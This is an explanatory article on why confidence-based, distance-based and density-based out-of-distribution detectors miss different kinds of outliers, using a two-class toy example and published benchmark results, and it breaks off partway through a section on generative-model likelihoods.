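# Why statistical, geometric and topological out-of-distribution detectors miss different outliers

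## The detection task and the kinds of outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. The task is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs will label an airplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from medicine, where such a model would misjudge an unknown disease, and from self-driving cars, which should hand control to a person when a scene is unfamiliar.

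Detectors rely on different quantities: the classifier's confidence, the probability density of the input, distances between inputs, and the topology (roughly, the connected pieces and holes) of a set of points. As a result, they miss different outliers. "Outlier" here means a single OOD input. Statisticians often use the word for an extreme draw from the same distribution, but such an input is only rare and still counts as ID.

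### From an input to a score

Most detectors have two parts, a score and a threshold. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) compute a single number s(x) for the input x, accept x as ID if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold, and flag it as OOD otherwise. A higher score means a more normal-looking input. Some papers flip the sign of the score, which reverses the inequality.

The raw material for the score usually comes from a classifier that already exists. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier receives a photograph x. Its layers turn the pixels into a vector z, the features, which sits in the second-to-last layer. The final layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W and produces one raw score per class, the logits, ℓ = Wz. (Many networks also add a constant for each class.) The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

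p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05.

Each family of detectors uses information from a different point along this path. Confidence scores use the logits or the softmax probabilities. Distance scores compare the input's features with those of training inputs. Density scores typically bypass the classifier and use a separate generative model, fitted to ID data, to estimate how probable x itself is. Topological scores need an object that has a shape, so they start from a cloud of points or a weighted graph and record the scales at which components and holes appear and disappear.

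The stage of the network a detector reads from matters because later stages can lose information about the input but cannot add any. Two inputs with identical features have identical logits and probabilities, so no score computed from those quantities can separate them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Training a network to tell trucks from cars does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so a dog that shares some truck features may be confidently classified as a truck.

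The final layer discards more information. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits the feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a residual at right angles to it. The predicted class's logit depends only on the first part, so two inputs can have the same winning logit and very different residuals. The other classes' logits may still depend on some of the residual, but a distance score can reflect differences that a confidence score may not.

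### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores twenty ID inputs and four outliers. One ID input scores 0.40, and the other nineteen score from 0.70 to 0.88 in steps of 0.01. The outliers score 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.95.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier. The example contains 80 pairs of an ID input and an outlier. The ID input scores higher in all 20 pairs with the outlier scored 0.10, all 20 with the one scored 0.30, 19 with the one scored 0.50, and none with the one scored 0.95. The total is 59 out of 80, an AUROC of about 0.74. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

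FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. At τ = 0.70, the detector accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs (95%) and one of the four outliers, so FPR95 is 25%. The true negative rate (TNR) at the same threshold is the share of outliers the detector rejects, here 75%.

Papers differ in which class they count as "positive", which affects whether their figures can be compared. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that puts many detectors through common tests, counts ID inputs as positive, as the example does. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts outliers as positive. Read literally, the false positive rate then becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. In the example, the detector would have to reject every input to catch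 all four outliers, which raises the rate from 25% to 100%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, also counts outliers as positive but still measures the rate at the point where 95% of ID data pass. AUROC is the same under either choice, provided the direction of the score is reversed too.

### Kinds of shift

Semantic shift introduces classes the model never trained on. Formally, the test and training labels have no class in common. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, so the input distribution P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and illustrates them with driving examples. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no such category, while driving at night among familiar categories is a covariate shift.

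Both kinds of shift are literally OOD, but in most benchmarks, detectors should flag only semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues argue for this using a blurry photograph of a dog, which they say should be classified as "dog" rather than flagged. Others count an input as OOD when the classifier gets it wrong. A detector can do well under one definition and badly under the other, which is one reason *ImageNet-OOD*, by Yang and colleagues, calls the task "notoriously ill-defined".

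To separate semantic shift (new classes) from covariate shift (a change in appearance, such as style), researchers collected 31,807 images from 637 classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K, a standard set of 1,000 image classes, and kept the photographic style as close to the original as they could. They found that recent detectors respond more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. When they zoomed a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the image fell more than 38% in the rankings of two recent detectors. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark by detecting a change of style that came with the new classes.

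The line between the shifts also depends on what the classifier has learned. If the only training classes are "dog" and "vehicle", the network may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle". The training labels don't determine whether a cat is then a new class or an unusual member of a known one.

Near-OOD outliers closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD outliers clearly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, *OpenOOD v1.5* uses photographs of other objects as near-OOD data, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD data. ImageNet's classes are too varied for this division, so *OpenOOD v1.5* instead sorts the datasets by how well existing detectors handled them. This is practical, but it makes the finding that near-OOD data are harder circular for ImageNet, because the groups were defined by difficulty. In both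 cases, "near" describes a whole dataset. An individual outlier may look nothing like the training data to a person and still have features very close to theirs, as the airplane shown to the cat-and-dog classifier may.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be evenly split between the two answers in both cases. She can look up the word in a dictionary, but no study of the coin will reveal the next toss.

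Applied to a classifier, the usual decomposition starts from several plausible models, such as networks trained from different starting points. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of their individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which measures how much the models disagree, is the epistemic part:

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + disagreement

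If two models classify an image as cat or dog and both give 50/50, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model gives 100% cat and the other 100% dog, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. A single softmax output of 50/50 could represent either case.

There are good reasons to doubt that OOD detection is simply the measurement of epistemic uncertainty, even though this uncertainty should be high wherever training data are missing. On the standard account, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. Li and colleagues observe that with unlimited data a model would then be sure of its parameters, but outliers would still exist. To test this, they fitted a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks on top of a network's features, with an approximate probability distribution over the classifier's weights. More ID data made the classifier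 worse at detecting outliers.

Young (2026) disputes the standard account in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In his construction, every training input sits at x = 0, where labels are coin flips. The label at x = 1 equals a hidden bit that has no effect at x = 0, so the training data carries no information about that bit. One bit of epistemic uncertainty therefore remains at x = 1 however much training data is collected, although a single labelled example from x = 1 would remove it.

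The two results are compatible because a linear layer extrapolates, so data in one region fix its output everywhere, whereas Young's data don't constrain the other region at all. Together, the results imply that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty far from the data depends heavily on what the model assumes about that region. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones.

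### Five types of outlier

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are All Outliers Alike?*, use the two terms geometrically. For them, aleatoric uncertainty is high close to a boundary between classes, and epistemic uncertainty is high far from the training data. They then ask whether an outlier is far from all the data or only from particular classes, and whether it departs along a direction in which the data vary a lot or a little. Their answers give five types:

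1. The outlier is far from all the training data.
2. It is far from every class but inside the pooled data. A single Gaussian fitted to all classes at once also covers the empty space between them.
3. It lies near a decision boundary, where two classes are about equally plausible.
4. It is far from its nearest class along a high-variance direction.
5. It is slightly off its nearest class along a low-variance direction.

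Types 4 and 5 are easier to understand with numbers. If a class has a standard deviation of 5 along one axis and 0.1 along another, an input 20 units from the mean along the wide axis is four standard deviations away. An input 0.4 units from the mean along the narrow axis is also four standard deviations away, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is fifty times smaller.

In a realistic test, a CIFAR-10 classifier received pictures of sea, road, bees and butterflies, which resemble the known classes ship, automobile and bird. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the features, one of these outliers fell near both cat and frog, and another near both airplane and automobile. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plot is weak evidence of exact position. More direct evidence comes from a toy experiment with two half-moon-shaped classes, in which each of four detectors missed at least one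 of three clusters of outliers.

The types overlap, since an input halfway between two well-separated classes belongs to both type 2 and type 3. A more serious problem is that all five types describe outliers in unusual places, so none covers an outlier whose features fall among those of a training class. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of the cats. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance (distance from a class mean, with each direction scaled by how much the data vary along it) reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

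### A running example

A small example can show how different signals score the same outliers. It has a two-dimensional feature space and two equally likely classes, each Gaussian with unit covariance (a standard deviation of 1 in every direction). The class centres are (−3, 0) and (3, 0), so the decision boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. The pooled data have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The four test points are all outliers.

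| Point | Position | Distance to nearest centre | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (12, 0) | 9 | An outlier far from all the data |
| Q | (0, 0) | 3, from both centres | An outlier on the boundary, inside the pooled data |
| R | (3, 4) | 4 | An outlier off to the side of one class |
| S | (3, 0) | 0 | An input of an unseen class whose features land on a class centre |

About one ID input in 90 lies 3 or more units from the centre of its own class, and about one in 3,000 lies 4 or more units away. Q would therefore be unusual as an ID input, R very unusual, and P practically impossible. Because the classes are round, we cannot use R to distinguish type 4 from type 5, but R does depart from the pooled data along the narrow direction. R and S are equally far from the decision boundary.

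S is an outlier because its class is unseen, even though its position is the most typical one an ID input could have. Zhang and colleagues propose a formal definition based on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls where the ID distribution has practically none. An unseen class has zero probability under the ID distribution, so S meets the definition wherever its features fall.

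A detector's blind spot is a set of outliers that receive the same scores as ID data. Blind spots can arise because a score reduces a whole input to one number, so many different inputs receive the same value. If the outliers' scores follow exactly the ID distribution, AUROC on them is 0.5, which is no better than chance, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of these outliers. Benchmark averages can hide such a blind spot. If it contains a tenth of the benchmark's outliers and the detector separates the rest perfectly from ID data, overall AUROC is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and FPR95 is only 9.5%.

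## Softmax confidence and other scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest detectors use only the logits that a classifier already computes, so they need no second model and usually no further training. But logits describe how the known classes compare with one another, so these detectors can miss an input that fits one known class much better than the others but belongs to none of them.

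### Softmax confidence and entropy

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), max_k p_k, as a score. Most later papers use it as a baseline.

In one test, a small network trained on handwritten digits received images of random noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, which is useless as an estimate of the chance that the label is right. But a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, and real digits usually scored even higher than the noise, so the AUROC was still 0.90.

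The ranking was worse for outliers close to the training data. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text reached an AUROC of 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of just the largest:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Inputs with low softmax entropy count as normal. The probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 (using natural logarithms). With two classes, the largest probability determines the other, so entropy and MSP always rank inputs identically. With more classes the rankings can differ, though Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which is closely related to entropy, gave results highly correlated with those of MSP.

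### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which modifies softmax confidence in two ways. First, it divides every logit by a temperature T:

p_k(x; T) = exp(ℓ_k / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

Second, it shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability, and runs the network again on the altered image:

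x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(x; T))

The shift tends to raise the confidence of ID images more than that of outliers, which makes the two groups easier to separate. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and crops from Tiny ImageNet (small photographs from 200 classes) as outliers, a temperature of 1,000 and an ε of 0.0012 reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. The researchers chose T and ε separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 images held out from it. A deployed detector would not have such images, although they reported that the choice of outliers for tuning made little difference.

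We can work out what a high temperature does. When T is large compared with the differences between logits, and there are K classes,

p_max ≈ (1/K) · (1 + G/T)

where G is the average of ℓ_max − ℓ_j over all the classes. ODIN's temperature therefore ranks inputs by their average logit gap, whereas ordinary softmax confidence depends mainly on the closest competitors. For example, the logits (5, 4, −10) have a softmax confidence of 0.73 and the logits (5, 3, 3) have 0.79. At T = 1,000 the order reverses, with 0.3351 for the first and 0.3338 for the second, because the first input's third class is so far behind.

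### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a confidence of 0.881.

Two later scores keep this overall level. One is the maximum logit, which is 2 for the first pair and 12 for the second. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found that it beat earlier detectors on large-scale tasks, including classification with hundreds of classes and images with several labels each.

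Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score. Its negative, which is high for normal-looking inputs, is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

−E(x) = T · log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k / T)

At T = 1, the two pairs score 2.13 and 12.13. The relation to softmax confidence is exact:

log MSP = ℓ_max − log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

The log of the softmax confidence is the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp, and the subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, which both terms share. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an outlier, a picture of a house number. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

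*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to its temperature, which moves the softmax score back towards the logits, and says that this observation led to maximum-logit scores. But a high temperature recovers only the size of the gaps between logits, not their overall level, so the logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) still receive the same score as each other at any given temperature.

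It is less clear whether the overall level of the logits is worth keeping. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the input's probability density, because training tends to raise the log-sum-exp on training data. But the training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so adding the same amount to every logit of an input leaves the loss unchanged. Nothing in the loss lowers the logits of inputs the network never trains on either, so their level on outliers is a by-product of the architecture and the training run.

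### LogitGap and a conflict in the evidence

A more recent score goes back to differences. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that ID inputs tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than outliers. Their score, LogitGap, is the mean gap between the top logit and the others:

LogitGap = (1/(K−1)) · Σ_{j≥2} (ℓ_(1) − ℓ_(j))

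Here ℓ_(1) is the largest logit, ℓ_(2) the second largest, and so on. In practice, LogitGap averages over only the highest-ranked logits, because the logits of very unlikely classes add noise. The logit pairs (2, 0) and (12, 10) both score 2, so LogitGap also discards the overall level of the logits.

Apart from a constant factor, the full average is the quantity G that determines softmax confidence at high temperature. The paper's main theorem guarantees that LogitGap accepts no more outliers than softmax confidence when the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K−1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet's thousand classes. At temperatures that high, the two scores usually rank inputs almost identically, so the theorem is of little use for comparing LogitGap with softmax confidence at its ordinary temperature of 1.

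The measured gains are modest. LogitGap was tested on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description, with the names of the ImageNet classes as descriptions. Averaged over three sets of outliers, FPR95 was 78.8% for softmax confidence and 74.9% for LogitGap, which means about three quarters of the outliers still passed with LogitGap.

One comparison in the same paper conflicts with the earlier results for energy. Both papers used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and included SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes) among their outlier datasets. FPR95 was as follows.

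| Test | Score | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, WideResNet | Softmax confidence | 48.5% | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, WideResNet | Energy | 35.6% | 52.8% | 40.1% |
| Liang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 25.8% | 35.0% | 42.3% |
| Liang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Energy | 35.2% | 51.8% | 54.9% |

The energy score does better on all three datasets with one network and worse on all three with the other. The tests differ in both training and architecture, so they do not show what caused the reversal, but one would expect it if training leaves the level of the logits largely undetermined.

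### Confidence far from the data

In the running example, the best possible classifier compares the densities of the two classes, which have centres at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). For an input at (x₁, x₂), the log-odds in favour of the right-hand class are

½[(x₁ + 3)² + x₂²] − ½[(x₁ − 3)² + x₂²] = 6x₁

The log-odds grow steadily as the input moves right, even far beyond the data. At S, the centre of the right-hand class, they are 18. At P = (12, 0), nine standard deviations beyond that centre, they are 72, and the classifier's confidence is within 10⁻³¹ of 1.

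This is correct if P must come from one of the two classes, as the classifier was built to assume. P would then almost certainly belong to the right-hand class, because the left-hand centre is even further away. But the classifier's outputs cannot indicate that both classes are very implausible.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks, a common type in which each hidden unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region the logits are Vx + a, for some fixed matrix V and vector a. The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α:

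1. Each region is convex, so the path αx cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one of them.
2. In that last region the logits are αVx + a. The difference between two logits grows in proportion to α, unless the two rows of V give exactly the same value on x.
3. The lead of one class therefore grows without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

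The result holds for almost every direction if no region's V has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. A more serious restriction is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images.

Their experiments suggest that the problem affects images anyway. They scaled up random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, more than 98% still received a confidence above 95% on each of the four training datasets.

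A fixed temperature does not solve this, because dividing the logits by T only means that α must be roughly T times larger. LogitGap also grows along this path, since it averages the gaps. The theorem does not determine whether the maximum logit and energy rise or fall. Both scores rise without limit if the winning logit rises along the path. But if every logit falls, both scores fall too, and a detector using either one flags the input even though its softmax confidence approaches 1.

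By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data. Its logits are sums of functions that peak at training points and fade to zero with distance, so all the logits approach zero there.

### Changes that leave the logits the same

In the running example, the second coordinate, x₂, contributes equally to both classes, so it cancels out of the log-odds. R = (3, 4) and S = (3, 0) therefore have identical logits, although R is four standard deviations from the nearest class centre.

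The same can happen in any network whose logits are a linear map of its features, ℓ = Wz. Suppose n is a direction in feature space with Wn = 0. Then

W(z + n) = Wz + Wn = Wz

Moving the features any distance along n leaves every logit unchanged. The directions with this property form the null space of W, so no function of the logits can detect a change within it. In the running example, the null space is the vertical axis.

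If a network has more feature dimensions than classes, the dimension of its null space is at least the difference between the two. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 feature dimensions, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on the logits. A network with fewer feature dimensions than classes, such as the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with 768, may have no null space. Its logits then retain all the information in the features, but a score that reduces them to a single number still loses most of it. Some scores, including ViM and the *CORE* score of Yang and colleagues, add back part of what the final layer drops.

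ODIN is a partial exception. Its temperature scaling alone would give two images with identical logits the same score, but it also shifts each image's pixels using gradients through the whole network, so they can shift differently and get different scores.

### Scoring the running example

The simplest logits with log-odds of 6x₁ are (−3x₁, 3x₁). To accept 95% of ID inputs, a detector must accept those at least 1.36 units from the decision boundary, where softmax confidence is about 0.9997 or higher.

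| Point | Logits | Softmax confidence | Negative energy | LogitGap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (12, 0) | (−36, 36) | 1 − 5 × 10⁻³² | 36.00 | 72 | Accept |
| Q (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | Flag |
| R (3, 4) | (−9, 9) | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.00 | 18 | Accept |
| S (3, 0) | (−9, 9) | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.00 | 18 | Accept |

Every score in the table, along with entropy and the maximum logit, depends only on a point's distance from the decision boundary, so they all rank the points in the same order. ODIN's shift moves each point slightly further from the boundary, which doesn't change the ranking. All these detectors catch Q and miss the other three outliers, and they rate P, the most extreme outlier, as the most normal input.

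The example also shows where energy departs from density. Up to a constant, the true log density of the ID data is

log p(x) = log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k) − ½(x₁² + x₂²)

The first term is the negative energy. The second is the same for both classes, so it doesn't affect which class is predicted, and these logits leave it out. This missing term is −72 for P, −12.5 for R and −4.5 for S. It would be enough to flag P and R, but it wouldn't help with S, whose position is typical of an ID input.

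### Confident outliers and ambiguous ID inputs

Li and colleagues measured how often outliers pass as normal by testing 14 networks on ImageNet against images from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). The average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for maximum logit, energy and entropy.

The averages combine datasets with opposite results. With ResNet-50, replacing softmax confidence with the maximum logit reduced FPR95 from 66.2% to 54.4% on Textures but raised it from 77.4% to 80.4% on ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes in images styled like ImageNet's. Larger models did better, but DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which learned its features from a huge collection of internet images, still accepted 56.2% of ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution under softmax confidence.

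All the logit scores performed at about chance on one class in the Textures dataset, images of stripes. Many of these images received very confident predictions, and the distribution of their uncertainty was indistinguishable from that of ID inputs. In a smaller experiment, a network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks with almost the same distribution of confidence as it had for real trucks. These results show that the logits fail to separate such outliers from ID inputs, but not whether the outliers have unusual features that the final layer drops, like R, or ordinary features, like S.

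ID inputs can also have low confidence, which causes false alarms. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and if a photograph shows both a keyboard and a mouse, it is reasonable for a classifier to divide its probability between them. When Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only about 0.6. Q illustrates why, since an ID input on the decision boundary would receive exactly the same logits.

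In principle, the level of the logits could help here. A photograph of two known objects might have logits of (12, 12), and a photograph of an unfamiliar object (0, 0). Both have a softmax confidence of 0.5, but their negative energies are 12.69 and 0.69. The result of about 0.6 suggests that real logits don't follow this pattern closely enough to help much.

Similar failures occur with text. Li and colleagues tested logit scores on BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, FPR95 was 95% to 96% for every logit score, which is what a random score would give. On QNLI, a dataset adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, FPR95 was between 83% and 88%.

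The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it appears. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change is a covariate shift, and there is little reason to reject SNLI's image captions if the model classifies them correctly. Under the convention that detectors should flag only semantic shift, accepting these inputs is not an error.

### Ensembles and Bayesian classifiers

An ensemble can reduce misplaced confidence by averaging the predictions of several networks. When the networks confidently predict different classes for an input, the averaged prediction is uncertain, and the detector can flag the input.

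This works only when the networks disagree. The theorem on ReLU networks applies to each member separately, so every member may give one class a probability close to 1 far from the data. If that class is the same for all members, the ensemble also gives it a probability close to 1. Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same shortcuts, and then all of them may place an unseen class inside the same known class, as happens with S.

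A Bayesian classifier averages its predictions over a probability distribution of plausible weights instead of using a single set of weights. This can catch some changes in the null space. Suppose that in the running example, the distribution for the weight on the vertical coordinate has a mean close to 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The log-odds at R, which is 4 units up, then have a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 4 × 3 = 12. Averaging over this distribution reduces the confidence at R to about 0.93, which is low enough for the detector to flag it. The confidence at S does not change, because its vertical coordinate is 0.

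The effect disappears with more training data. With a hundred times as many training inputs, the standard deviation of the weight would fall by roughly a factor of ten, to 0.3. The log-odds at R would then vary by only 1.2 around 18, and the confidence there would return to near certainty. R would still be just as far from the data, but there would be little uncertainty left that height is irrelevant to telling the two classes apart.

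This mechanism explains why, in an experiment by Li and colleagues, more ID data made a Bayesian classifier worse at detecting outliers. As training data increased, the distribution over the final layer's weights narrowed, and detection performance approached that of a classifier with a single fixed set of weights. Li and colleagues also object more broadly that even a perfect account of the uncertainty would concern which known label applies. This can differ from uncertainty about whether any label applies, as P and the photographs of several objects show.

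The experiment addresses only part of the objection, though, because it keeps the features fixed. Each member of an ensemble learns its own features, so the members' disagreement need not shrink in the same way. In Young's example, epistemic uncertainty remains even with unlimited data, which shows that a richer model can stay uncertain where its training data provide no information.

### Training the logits on outliers

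If ordinary training leaves the logits undetermined on outliers, developers can add outliers to the training set. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network with a loss that pushes the energy of ID images below one threshold and the energy of outliers above another. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the internet. Before fine-tuning, replacing softmax confidence with energy had reduced average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Fine-tuning reduced it further, to 3.3%.

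The outliers used in training affect how far such gains extend. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images and on versions of them slightly altered to raise confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, AUROC rose from 0.827 to 1.000 on noise and from 0.850 to 0.981 on house numbers. It fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852, on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes.

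Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they added an outlier class to a classifier. The known classes were keyboard and porcupine, and the training outliers were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outliers but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier class. They also found that training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a broad set of outliers reduced its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

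## Density estimates from generative models

A generative model learns from ID inputs, usually without labels, to estimate their probability density p(x). In the running example, this density includes the term that the logits leave out. The obvious detector flags inputs with low density. This works well in the running example, but on real images the model can assign higher density to outliers than to its training data.

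### How a model gives an input a likelihood

In this field, an input's likelihood is the density or probability that a model assigns to it. Different types of model compute likelihood differently.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, treats an image as a sequence of pixel values x₁, ..., x_D and predicts each value from the ones before it. The log-likelihood is a sum over the sequence:

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x₁, ..., x_{d−1})

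An image therefore has a high likelihood if its pixels are easy to predict one after another.

A normalizing flow, such as Glow or RealNVP, uses an invertible function f to turn an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size. Training adjusts f so that the vectors for ID images resemble draws from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard normal. The log-likelihood is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

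The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. For example, if one-dimensional ID data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, f(x) = x/2 turns them into a standard normal. The original data spread the same probability over twice the width, so their density at x is half of p_Z(x/2).

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Computing its exact likelihood is slow, so a detector can instead use the diffusion loss, the model's average error when it denoises the input at many noise levels. With suitable weights on the noise levels, this loss approximates a bound on the log-likelihood, so the detector can treat a low loss as a sign of high likelihood. Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a code and reconstruct it, also provide a bound on the log-likelihood.

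Papers often report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher likelihood. A model that gave equal probability to all 256 possible pixel values would score 8.

### Why low likelihood seemed the natural test

The idea of rejecting low-density inputs goes back at least to work by Bishop in 1994. A classifier's predictions are unreliable in regions where its training data are sparse. Because a density must integrate to one, training that raises the density of ID inputs should lower it elsewhere.

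In the running example, we can use the true density, so there is no modeling error. About 95% of ID inputs have a log density above −5.5.

| Point | Log density | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| P (12, 0) | −43.0 | Flag |
| Q (0, 0) | −6.3 | Flag |
| R (3, 4) | −10.5 | Flag |
| S (3, 0) | −2.5 | Accept |

Density catches P and R, which all the logit scores missed. It also narrowly catches Q but still misses S. If real models estimated density this well, low likelihood would be a strong test for every outlier in an unusual place.

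### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, computed the likelihood of images of house numbers from SVHN, and found the opposite of what they expected.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
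| CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test set | 2.389 |

The model assigned higher likelihoods to the house-number images (SVHN) than to the photographs it had trained on. The average gap between the two test sets is 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, or about 2,300 nats per image (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Histograms showed that the whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods had shifted upward, so a few extreme images could not explain the gap.

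PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal. Glow also showed it when trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and tested on handwritten digits, and when trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and tested on SVHN. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the reversal was present throughout training. The reversal goes only one way, as a Glow model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood.

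One possible cause was the volume term, which was much higher for SVHN. But the reversal remained when Nalisnick and colleagues modified Glow so that this term was the same for every image. For this modified model, they approximated the log-likelihood with a second-order expansion around the mean image. If two datasets have the same mean, the expansion predicts a higher average likelihood for the one whose pixels vary less. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, and SVHN's variance is lower in all three colour channels, so the expansion predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that moving an image's pixels towards grey raises its likelihood. The original Glow model gave the highest likelihood to images of a single constant colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

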